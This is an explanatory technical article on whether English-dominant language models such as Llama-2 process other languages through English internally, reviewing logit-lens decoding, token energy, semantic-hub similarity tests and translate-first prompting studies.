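# Do English-Dominant Language Models Reason in English Internally?

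## What "reasoning in English" could mean

Many large language models are trained mostly on English text, but they still answer questions in Chinese, French or Swahili, often well. Researchers have not settled what happens inside a model between a French question and its French answer. One popular explanation is that the model "thinks in English" and translates at the end.

One experiment shows why people find that answer attractive. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave one of Meta's Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", with the translation left blank. The model correctly filled in "花". The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens to convert the model's intermediate results, which are vectors of numbers, into words. In the middle of the model, the most probable word was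 "flower", even though neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English.

Researchers call Llama-2 an English-dominant model because English made up 89.70% of its training text. Chinese made up only 0.13%, though that was still 2.6 billion of the two trillion words and word pieces in the training text. Wendler and colleagues did not quite accept that "flower" was the middle step of a translation from French into English and then into Chinese. "Thinks in English" can mean at least four different things, and distinguishing them requires some understanding of what the intermediate vectors are.

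### From tokens to the next word

Llama-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. The Chinese word "花" ("flower") is a single token, but many non-English words have no token of their own. Only 13% of the Russian words that Wendler and colleagues used had one.

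The model starts by looking up each token in a table and replacing it with an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. One can picture such a list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The arrow then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest, and every layer adds something to it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \Delta$$

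Here $h_{\text{old}}$ is a token's hidden state as it enters a layer, and $h_{\text{new}}$ is its hidden state as it leaves. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token, and it has the same number of entries at every layer. The layer computes the addition $\Delta$ from the hidden states of that token and all earlier ones, which is how information about "fleur" reaches the position where the Chinese word has to appear.

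After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is itself an arrow in the same space. The score of token $t$ is the dot product of its row with the hidden state, $z_t = u_t \cdot h$, so a token scores high when its row points in roughly the direction of the hidden state. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

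$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Softmax stretches differences: a token whose score is 3 points higher than another's comes out about twenty times as probable.

One can apply the same matrix to a hidden state from any layer, such as layer 20, and get a list of probable words, which is how "flower" turned up. But the probabilities always add up to one over the vocabulary, so decoding always returns some token, even if the hidden state doesn't correspond to any word. The decoded words also don't reflect any part of the hidden state that lies at right angles to the rows of the matrix, because that part doesn't affect the scores. Later layers may still depend heavily on it.

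Researchers can also compare two hidden states directly, without mapping them to the vocabulary. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A raw value is hard to interpret in thousands of dimensions, so Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, test whether the hidden state of a Chinese sentence is closer to that of its English translation than to that of an unrelated English sentence.

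### Four readings of the claim

**Translation into English words.** In the popular press's version, the model would hold actual English words at some layer, work on them as it works on an English prompt, and then translate the result. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 ERR News article by Rait Piir, which says the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". English would be a pivot language, as when an interpreter gets from Estonian to Japanese by way of English. The model would then lose distinctions that English lacks, unless it kept the original wording alongside. French, for example, calls a river that reaches the sea a "fleuve" and one that flows into another river a "rivière", while English uses "river" for both.

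**Concepts that lie nearer to English.** Wendler and colleagues settled on this interpretation, in which the middle layers work in a "concept space". For example, a hidden state there might represent the idea of a flower, the context, and the language the answer must be in. Because the model was trained on so much English, that state lies closer to the row for "flower" than to the row for "花", so decoding it yields "flower". Wendler and colleagues still accept that English is a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Wu and colleagues hold a similar view, that one "scaffolded" space serves all languages and the tokens of the dominant training language describe it best.

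**A shared space that favours no language.** Here too a French sentence and its Chinese translation end up in nearly the same place, but that place is no closer to English than to any other language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives this possibility some support. It found shared representations in models trained on different proportions of English, even where English, or any dominant language, was missing. However, a space shared by all languages can still be closer to one of them.

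**Separate processing in each language.** The model might keep a region of the space for Chinese and process Chinese there. Wu and colleagues describe this as a partition into disjoint subspaces. This is the least popular of the four possibilities, mainly because Llama-2 would have had to learn everything it can do in Chinese from 0.13% of its training text.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, consider three hypotheses: an English-centric space, a language-agnostic space and a language-specific space. Their "English-centric" covers both translation into English words and concepts that lean toward English. They count the result of Wendler and colleagues as evidence for the language-agnostic hypothesis, although Wendler and colleagues wrote that their concept space lies closer to English than to other languages. The same experiment can therefore be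 classified in two ways, depending on how the categories are defined. Popular summaries make the distinction even less clear. In the blog post *do language models think in english*, a reader of the paper by Schut and colleagues reports that "it looks as though it goes via English", which could equally mean translation into English words or concepts that lean toward English.

Decoding alone cannot show that a model makes any use of the English it appears to contain. The English might be a by-product of training on English text, with no effect on the answer. For that reason researchers also alter hidden states and watch the output. They copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another (activation patching), or they add a vector that pushes the output toward some topic or language (a steering vector). The four readings lead to different expectations:

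| Reading | Decoding the middle layers | Altering the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into English words | English words throughout, including small grammatical ones | Replacing one English word's representation with another's changes the answer to match; vectors made from English text work best |
| Concepts nearer to English | English for words that carry meaning; much of the hidden state has no bearing on the decoded word | Vectors made from any language work, English ones somewhat better |
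| Shared space without a favourite | No language regularly ahead, yet translations have similar hidden states | Vectors made from any language work about equally well |
| Separate processing | The language of the input; translations no more alike than unrelated sentences | Vectors made from another language do little |

Schut and colleagues state one of these expectations explicitly: if the space were universal, steering should succeed about equally well whichever language supplied the vector. The first two rows are the hardest to separate because both predict "flower" for "fleur", and both are consistent with a small advantage for English steering vectors. Evidence on grammatical words, or on the part of the hidden state that decoding misses, would help distinguish them.

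The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results. Wu and colleagues examined BLOOM, a model with a fairly even mix of training languages. Translations of the same sentence had similar hidden states in its middle layers, even though those layers mostly decoded into symbols with no clear meaning. Probes, which are procedures for naming the language of a hidden state, can also disagree with each other. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three probes to the same hidden states and got three different distributions over languages. They treat a model's "latent language" as something that researchers infer but never observe.

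Each reading of "reasoning in English" could also be true of only some of a model's processing. For example, a model could pass nouns through something close to English but process conjunctions without it.

### Choosing a word, drawing an inference, writing it down

The word "reasoning" is as problematic as the word "English". The "fleur" prompt requires the model to choose one word, and "flower" is the English version of that answer rather than a premise from which the answer follows.

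*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a model does draw an inference internally. The researchers studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, depends on a fact that the prompt leaves out, that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found a group of internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) for Texas that were active before the model produced any word. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the swap is good evidence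 that the Texas step contributed to the answer.

The Dallas prompt was in English, so it can't show which language a model uses internally. To show that a model reasons in English about a French question, researchers would have to find the equivalent of the Texas step, establish that it is nearer to English than to French, and show that changing it changes the French answer. Most experiments in this field test less than this. Wendler and colleagues had models translate a word, repeat a word and fill in a blank. Schut and colleagues let models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. They conclude that models "reason in an English-centric way", but apart from an experiment on capital cities, they mostly measured how models select words.

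A model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out in ordinary sentences before giving its answer, is a separate matter. The language of these steps is visible to anyone. But a model may write them in German while its middle layers decode into English, so a finding about the language of the written steps does not apply to the middle layers, or vice versa.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied written and internal reasoning together in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They took models that produce long written reasoning, made them write it in the language of the question, cut the text off at various points and demanded an answer. With none of the reasoning visible, the models got about a fifth of grade-school maths problems right on the first try in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Some of these correct answers came from memory,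 since when the researchers changed one number in problems that a model had solved this way, it still gave the old answer roughly 30% of the time. Early correct answers almost vanished on competition problems. The researchers used a score between 0 and 1 that credits correct answers only to the extent that the answer has not yet appeared in the visible text. For their smallest model, working in English, the score fell from 0.38 on the school problems to 0.03 on the competition ones.

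This is closer to reasoning than choosing between "flower" and "花", but it is harder to assign to a language. The answers are numerals, which are the same in all eleven languages of the study, so decoding an early "18" does not show whether the model reached it in English or in Thai. Liu and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity to compare hidden states instead. Hidden states for languages with plenty of training text were closer to the English ones than those for languages with little, such as Telugu, which they take as a sign of an English-centred pathway. They note that kinship between languages may explain part of the pattern.

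### Translating first, as a prompting method

Before anyone looked inside the models, the question came up in practice, because translating a question into English often improved the answer. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, had professional translators put 250 school maths problems into ten languages. They then compared four ways of getting an answer: no written steps, steps in the language of the question, steps in English, and steps in English after Google Translate had turned the question itself into English. These are the average percentages of correct answers over the ten languages and English:

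| Model | No steps | Steps in the question's language | Steps in English | Question translated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.7 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 45.6 |
| PaLM-540B | 18.6 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3's score in Telugu rose from 0.4% with reasoning steps in Telugu to 42.8% after translation. PaLM, which was much stronger in most of these languages, gained far less.

Google Translate is a separate system, though, and it learned from translated text that the language model may never have seen. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, removed that advantage by having each model translate the question and then answer its own translation. The gains were smaller but mostly remained. The average score over five tasks rose from 43.1% to 46.6% for the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2. The smallest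 model they tested gained 0.3 points.

If LLaMA already translated every question into English internally, and did it well, then writing out the translation should not have helped. The improvement suggests that whatever the model does internally with a non-English question works less well than translating it in writing. This evidence is weak, because a written translation also gives the model more text to compute over, and the researchers had used Google Translate for some of the non-English prompts in the comparison.

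The same experiments count against strictly separate processing. On the maths problems, without translation, LLaMA-30B scored 15.5%, while no version of XGLM, a model designed to be multilingual, scored above 1.7%. Yet the largest XGLM did better than LLaMA on most of the other tasks. Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that LLaMA transfers mathematical ability from English to other languages, but accuracy figures cannot show how. Wendler and colleagues then investigated whether models also go through English when they are not prompted to do so.

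## Single-word prompts read with the logit lens

Wendler and colleagues wanted to know which language, if any, the vectors in Llama-2's middle layers correspond to. They gave the model prompts with only one sensible next word, then used the logit lens to compute the probabilities of that word and its English equivalent after every layer.

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens dates from 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that a blogger applied the unembedding matrix of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to hidden states from the model's earlier layers. The decoded predictions moved fairly steadily toward the model's final answer.

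Since every layer only adds to the hidden state, the final state is the one after layer $j$ plus whatever the later layers add. The model's real scores are therefore

$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(h_j + \Delta_{j+1} + \Delta_{j+2} + \dots + \Delta_m\right)$$

Here $U$ is the unembedding matrix, $m$ is the number of layers, and $\Delta_{j+1}$ is the addition that layer $j+1$ makes. "Norm" is a step in which the model rescales the vector to a standard length. The logit lens sets all the later additions to zero:

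$$z_j = U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_j)$$

After softmax, the result is the prediction that the model would make if it stopped after layer $j$. For the "fleur" prompt, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run Llama-2 on the whole prompt and save the hidden state of the last token after each layer. The Chinese word has to come next, so this is the position where the model prepares it.
2. Rescale each saved state and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which gives 32,000 scores per layer.
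3. Apply softmax, and read off the probabilities of "花" and "flower".

A model keeps processing the hidden state after layer 20, though, so nothing in its training requires the state there to be decodable with the unembedding matrix, and in some models it isn't. When Belrose and colleagues applied the lens to BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. The lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the input. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

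Llama-2 is easier to interpret because its middle layers decode into words that fit the prompt. A general bias toward English tokens could still favor English in those layers, but it couldn't explain why "flower" in particular appears for "fleur".

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a fix for the logit lens, but Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it could hide the English they were looking for. The tuned lens is trained to move every layer's reading toward the model's final answer, which was not in English.

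### Prompts with one right answer

Even a sensible decoded word may belong to more than one language. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore needed answers that were obvious from the prompt and belonged to only one language.

They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens, and found 139, mostly nouns. The Chinese and English answers therefore each have their own entry in the list of probabilities. If an answer took up several tokens, the lens would show only the first, and words from several languages can start with the same token.

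They used the words in three tasks:

- **Translation.** The model has to translate a word into Chinese, as in the "fleur" prompt. There were 353 of these prompts: 120 from German, 118 from French and 115 from Russian.
- **Repetition.** The model sees several Chinese words, each written twice, and then one word written once, which it has to write again. There was one prompt for each of the 139 words.
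- **Cloze.** The model has to fill in the missing word in a sentence, after two solved examples. The sentence for "flower" describes something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. GPT-4 wrote the sentences in English, and the researchers had them translated. There were again 139 prompts.

Every translation and repetition prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to start the answer.

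The researchers also ran the tasks with German, French and Russian answers. They translated the word list with DeepL and dropped words that start with the same token as their English equivalents. "Photographier" had to go, for example, because it shares "photo" with "photograph". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of them have no token of their own, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the word:

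$$P(\text{language}) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w)} P(t)$$

For "flower", the set $\text{Start}(w)$ includes "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as the whole word. The probabilities for the two languages don't have to add up to one, since the rest goes to other tokens.

This measure counts only one word per language. A hidden state that decoded to "blossom" would count as neither English nor Chinese. Later work has relaxed this restriction. For example, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up synonyms in 13 languages.

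### The three phases

Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. All three behaved similarly in the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then began to decline, while the Chinese word's grew slowly. Finally, the Chinese word's probability overtook the English word's and rose steeply over the last five layers.

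The researchers also measured how uncertain the decoded prediction was at each layer. The usual measure of this is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\,\log_2 P(t)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one token is certain, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, it would be about 15 bits. These are the results for translation into Chinese in the largest model:

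| Layers | Entropy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is close to a random guess over the whole vocabulary. Wendler and colleagues think that the first 40 layers are still doing something useful, joining word pieces into words and words into larger units of meaning, but are not yet predicting the next token. The logit lens can't confirm this, because it decodes only next-token predictions.

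The source language never appeared in the model's intermediate predictions. When the model translated from French to Chinese, the probability of the French word stayed at zero in every layer, even though the word was in the prompt. This is only weak evidence against separate processing in each language, because the researchers looked only at the last position in the prompt, where the model has to produce a Chinese word and is unlikely to predict a French one.

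They also plotted the path of the hidden states on a two-dimensional map for prompts that asked the 70B model to translate from German into Chinese. Each hidden state lies close to the tokens that the logit lens gives a high probability. The English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters, and the paths passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The researchers take the clusters as a sign that a hidden state that decodes to "flower" also raises the probability of English words in general.

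Mistral-7B, a model from a different company, showed the same phases for Chinese. So did Llama-2-7B when it translated into Estonian, although it gave the right answer less often. Its success rate on the Estonian cloze task was 0% after the last layer. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied hidden states between runs of three newer models and found a default English signal first, the content one layer later and the target language last.

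### Token energy

So far, the evidence consists of probabilities, and these depend only on the part of a hidden state that affects the scores. Wendler and colleagues therefore also measured how large that part is. They called their measure token energy, and its square is a ratio of two averages:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

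The numerator measures how closely the hidden state $h$ lines up with the rows $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix, using squared cosines so that a row pointing the opposite way also counts as lined up. The denominator measures how closely the rows line up with one another. The energy is 100% when the hidden state is as close to the tokens as a typical token is, and 0% when it is at right angles to every row.

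In the 70B model, token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the decoded word switched from English to Chinese. The formula gives the square of token energy, so the overlap between the hidden state and the rows was only about 4% of a typical token's before the rise and 9% after it.

When token energy is low, the logit lens misses most of the hidden state because most of the vector's length lies in directions that barely affect the token scores. The decoded word would stay nearly the same if that part of the vector pointed somewhere else.

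Every direction in Llama-2 is at least slightly visible to the logit lens, because the 32,000 rows of the unembedding matrix together span all 8,192 dimensions. But the rows vary more along some dimensions than others, and the quarter of dimensions with the most variation accounts for half of the total.

Such a small overlap can still produce a confident prediction, with an entropy of only 1 or 2 bits, because the vectors are long. After rescaling, a hidden state in the 70B model has a length of about 90, while the average row has a length of 1.52. If two rows of that length differ by 0.1 in their cosine with the hidden state, their scores differ by 90 × 1.52 × 0.1, or nearly 14, which softmax turns into odds of almost a million to one.

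Wendler and colleagues assumed that the model could use the part of the hidden state that the lens misses, but they didn't test this. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in newer models, in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*. They picked out the 5% of directions that affect the vocabulary scores least. They also gave the models passages containing a planted false fact and asked questions about them, to see whether the models would follow the passage.

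Qwen3-8B normally preferred the passage's answer 88% of the time, but only 22% of the time after the researchers shuffled the low-effect directions among the words of the text in just four layers. Shuffling directions with more effect on the scores, chosen to do equal damage to the model's general predictions, lowered the rate only to 81%. Shuffling the low-effect directions hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions without a passage. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%. These experiments show that a model can depend heavily on information that the logit lens barely shows, though they did not test language choice.

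### A worked example in three dimensions

Wendler and colleagues illustrate their interpretation with a sketch in three dimensions instead of 8,192. A similar numerical example shows how a hidden state can decode to English without containing anything specifically English.

Suppose that the x-axis stands for the language of the output token, with English on the negative side and Chinese on the positive side. The y-axis stands for the concept of a flower. The z-axis is invisible to the vocabulary, because every row of the unembedding matrix has a zero there. The model could use it to store the context or the language that the prompt asks for. There are only two tokens:

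$$u_{\text{flower}} = (-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) \qquad u_{\text{花}} = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$$

Both rows have length 1, but the row for "flower" points more toward the concept axis, which is the English bias in this example.

Now take a hidden state from the middle of the model, $h = (0, 5, 10)$. Its x-value is zero, so it has no output-language component at all. Leaving out the rescaling step, the scores are

$$z_{\text{flower}} = (-0.6)(0) + (0.8)(5) + (0)(10) = 4$$

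$$z_{\text{花}} = (0.8)(0) + (0.6)(5) + (0)(10) = 3$$

With only two tokens, the probability of "flower" is $e^4/(e^4 + e^3)$, or 73%. The logit lens would show English, although the state is neutral between the two languages. The 10 on the z-axis doesn't affect the result, even though it makes up 80% of the vector's squared length.

Later layers then move the state to $(3, 4, 0)$, adding a Chinese component and setting the z-component, which is no longer needed, to zero. The score for "flower" is now −1.8 + 3.2 = 1.4 and the score for "花" is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so "花" gets 97% of the probability.

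One can work out the token energy as well. The two rows are at right angles to each other, so the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each row with itself, is 0.5. For the middle state, the average squared cosine with the rows is 0.1, which gives an energy of $\sqrt{0.1/0.5}$, or about 45%. The table adds an early state that lies entirely on the z-axis:

| Hidden state | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" | Probability of "flower" | Token energy |
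|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: (0, 0, 11) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Middle: (0, 5, 10) | 4 | 3 | 73% | 45% |
| Late: (3, 4, 0) | 1.4 | 4.8 | 3% | 100% |

This reproduces the order of the three phases (no preference, then English, then Chinese) and the rise in energy at the end. But it differs from the real Llama-2, where energy was about the same in the first two phases and still far below 100% in the last layer.

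The example also shows that "closer to English" describes a relation between the hidden state and the vocabulary. Swapping the concept components of the two rows would make the same middle state decode to Chinese. Wendler and colleagues didn't compare models trained on different mixtures of languages, so they couldn't test whether the amount of English in the training data causes the lean toward English. Bayazit and colleagues later ran similar prompts on two more multilingual models, Aya-23 and Apertus, and found that English was a weaker competitor in both.

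### Why the researchers settled on concepts

The English phase alone could mean either that the model translates into English words or that it works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages. Wendler and colleagues chose the second explanation, mainly because of token energy.

Token energy stayed at around 20% through all thirty layers of the English phase. It would have been high if the hidden state had held only the English word "flower", because the state would then lie close to that word's row. The researchers concluded that a state in this phase also holds a lot of other information, including the target language. The last ten layers then use this information to choose a Chinese word and discard what they no longer need, which would explain why energy rises there.

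This is a good argument against the simplest version of the translation story, in which English words replace everything else. It is weaker against a version in which the model holds an English word alongside other information, because token energy measures how much of a state affects the vocabulary scores, but not whether that part favors English. In the three-dimensional example, the hidden state $(-3, 4, 10)$ has an English component, unlike the neutral state. It gives "flower" a score of 5 and "花" a score of 0, so English gets 99% of the probability. Yet its token energy is 45%, the same as the neutral state's.

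The two-dimensional map gives some reason to think that the states have a real English component. A state that represented only the concept of a flower should raise the probability of "flower" and "花", but there is no obvious reason for it to raise the probability of unrelated English words, as the clusters suggest it does. However, reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances, and the rows for English words may all share a direction that reflects how common the words are more than their language.

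Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the concept space, and they describe their tasks as toy-like. A noun such as "flower" has a close equivalent in most languages, so a model that translated into English words and one that worked with concepts would usually give the same answer. The experiment shows that English words are the easiest to decode from Llama-2's middle layers and suggests that those layers hold much more than the words.

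### Repetition and tokenization

The repetition task only requires the model to copy a word, not understand it. Even so, in German, French and Russian, the English equivalent became probable before the right answer did. The researchers suggest that the model may have to understand the prompt to recognise that the task is to copy, and that this understanding happens in the concept space.

The English phase was weaker than in the other tasks, though, because the right answer started to rise earlier. In Chinese, the right answer rose at the same time as its English equivalent or faster. This was the only exception to the English-first pattern in the four main languages.

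Wendler and colleagues offer tokenization as a possible cause. Their lists contain very different shares of words that have a token of their own:

| Language | Words in the repetition task | Single-token words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |

When the vocabulary has a token for the whole word in a given language, the hidden state can move directly toward that token's row. Otherwise, the next token is only a fragment. Many unrelated words may start with that fragment, so its row is unlikely to lie close to the concept of any one of them. The English word would then be the nearest token that expresses the concept. If this is right, having few whole-word tokens for a language pushes the model toward English when it processes that language.

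The imbalance persists in newer models. Schut and colleagues ran a list of words through Llama-3.1-70B's tokenizer and found an average of 1.39 tokens per word in English, 1.80 in Mandarin, 2.03 in French and 2.12 in German.

But tokenization can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese words were also single tokens in the translation and cloze tasks, where English clearly came first, so having a token available is not enough to avoid the English phase. The explanation also fits poorly with the Estonian results. Only one of the 99 Estonian words had its own token, so Estonian should have shown a particularly strong English phase. But when Llama-2-7B copied Estonian words, the Estonian answer was already more probable than the English one in the middle layers, much as in Chinese.

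Bayazit and colleagues point to a simpler difference between the tasks. A repetition prompt already contains the written answer, so the model can copy it without retrieving a concept and finding a word for it. When they reran the copy and cloze tasks on Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, the right language reached higher and sharper probabilities in the copy task. Copying could explain why the English phase is weaker in repetition than in translation, and it fits the Estonian result. It doesn't explain why Chinese and Russian differ within the repetition task, since the prompt contains the answer in both cases. Tokenization might account for that difference, but so might the larger differences between the two languages and their scripts.

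In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that the form of the output matters. They used the same three tasks on Gemma-2, Llama-2 and Mistral models, with languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. English again appeared from the middle layers onward, but in the last layers, pieces of the target word often appeared in Latin letters before the model switched to the native script. For example, when Llama-2-7B translated the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi, pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin spelling, appeared between layers 20 and 29.

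This happened in six of the seven languages they measured, all except Chinese, and was far more common at the end of a word than at the beginning. In most languages, Latin-letter pieces appeared in at most 1% of cases when the model produced a word's first token, but in up to 20% when it produced the last. Saji and colleagues suspect a link to the number of tokens per word, but say this needs more research. Wendler and colleagues' measure would have missed most of these pieces because they looked only at the start of each answer and counted only the English word and the word in its usual script.

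A better test of the tokenization explanation would compare words that have their own token with words that don't, within a single language. The French and German lists contain plenty of both, but the published curves average over all the words in each list.

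## Running text and which words appear in English first

Wendler and colleagues used prompts with only one sensible next word, usually a noun. An ordinary sentence can usually continue in several ways, and many of its words, such as "of" or "because", mean little on their own. Two groups have since applied the logit lens to ordinary text. Wu and colleagues ran models on Chinese Wikipedia articles, and Schut and colleagues had models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Both found a lot of English in the middle layers, though in two of the models Schut and colleagues tested, the English rarely included grammatical words.

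### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues based their main idea on a neuroscience theory in which separate regions of the human brain handle sight, hearing and so on, and a "semantic hub" in the anterior temporal lobe combines their information into meanings. Their semantic hub hypothesis is that language models have a comparable shared space in their middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings are close together, even if one is in Chinese and the other in English. The early layers would bring an input into this space, and the last layers would turn the result back into words of the right language.

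The hypothesis also covers models trained mostly on one language. If that language is English, hidden states in the shared space should lie closer to English tokens than to tokens of other languages, even while the model processes Chinese.

Wu and colleagues have a test for each part. In the similarity test, they take a Chinese sentence $c$, its English translation $e$ and an unrelated English sentence $e'$. If $h(c)$ is the hidden state at the last token of $c$ after some middle layer, the hypothesis predicts that

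$$\cos(h(c),\, h(e)) > \cos(h(c),\, h(e'))$$

In the continuation test, the input is an unfinished Chinese text. Here $h$ is the hidden state at its last token, $u_{\text{zh}}$ is the unembedding row of the next Chinese word, and $u_{\text{en}}$ is the row of that word's English translation. The prediction is that

$$u_{\text{en}} \cdot h > u_{\text{zh}} \cdot h$$

For example, after "这篇论文太难" ("This paper is so hard to"), the hidden state should be closer to "write" than to "写", the Chinese word for "write". The dot products that measure this closeness are the logit lens scores, and softmax doesn't change their order. The test is therefore whether "write" has a higher probability than "写" under the lens.

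A model can pass the similarity test without favoring English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a GPT-2 model trained only on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese showed the same pattern of sharing as an English-dominant model. Only the continuation test is specific to English, and it compares English with just one other language.

### Chinese sentences and their translations

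For the similarity test, Wu and colleagues used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They ran both versions through Llama-2, Llama-3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, all small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

English-dominant models tend to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence, so the hidden state at the end of the sentence might reflect the coming switch rather than how the model processes Chinese. The models were less likely to switch languages mid-sentence, so the researchers added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of every sentence.

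The hidden states of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of two unrelated sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. The added words can't explain this, because the unrelated sentences ended with them too. Numerals might contribute a little, since they are often the same in both versions, but Chinese and English otherwise have few tokens in common. The result is good evidence against strictly separate processing in each language.

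However, some languages overlap less than others in a model's hidden states. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compared Llama-3-8B's hidden states for questions in five languages, using 1,000 questions per language. Japanese and Korean did not fully merge into the shared region, even in the middle layers.

### Predicting the next word of a Chinese article

For the continuation test, Wu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of the model's 32 layers, the English word was clearly more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only at the very end. Wendler and colleagues found the same order with single-word prompts.

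However, the researchers could use only a small share of the positions in the text. Llama-3 splits "今天是开心的一天" ("Today is a happy day") into six tokens, some of which are only parts of words, such as the two that make up "开心" ("happy"). The researchers kept a position only if the next token was a complete Chinese word with a suitable English translation in a dictionary, which in this sentence left only "今天" ("today"). The test shows that the single-word result holds in natural contexts, but mainly for words that are easy to match with an English word.

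They also measured the language of the decoded tokens without looking for any particular word, which let them include every position in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They first counted how often each token $t$ occurs in web text in each language, then applied Bayes' rule, treating all languages as equally likely beforehand:

$$P(\text{language} \mid t) = \frac{P(t \mid \text{language})}{\sum_{\ell} P(t \mid \ell)}$$

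If "an" made up 0.4% of English tokens and 0.1% of French ones, and appeared in no other language, it would count as 80% English and 20% French. The researchers weighted these percentages by each token's logit lens probability and averaged them over the text.

When Llama-2 and Llama-3 processed Chinese, English led in the middle layers and Chinese led only in the last ones. None of the other languages in the comparison led at any layer.

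However, neither measurement compares the correct English word with unrelated English words, so part of the lead in both could come from a general bias of the logit lens toward English tokens. Short tokens also cause errors, because the same word piece can occur in many languages. *LinguaMap* (2026) addresses this by joining decoded pieces into whole words before a language-identification program labels them.

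### A French sentence, word by word

Schut and colleagues let the models generate their own text. In one example, they gave Llama-3.1-70B the opening "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed gently on the"). The model continued with "eau au calme du lac. Le soleil" (roughly, "water in the calm of the lake. The sun").

The model runs through all its layers for each token it writes, so the researchers could decode a separate series of hidden states for each one. The decoded words included "water" before the model wrote "eau", "lake" before "lac", and "sun" before "soleil". No English equivalent appeared before "du" ("of the") or "Le" ("The").

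The decoded words don't form an English draft of the sentence. The blog post *do language models think in english* describes other decoded words, including "river", "weather" and the place names Ontario and Westbrook. These look like associations with boats and lakes, and aren't translations of anything the model wrote. The post suggests that "Ontario" comes from "Lake Ontario".

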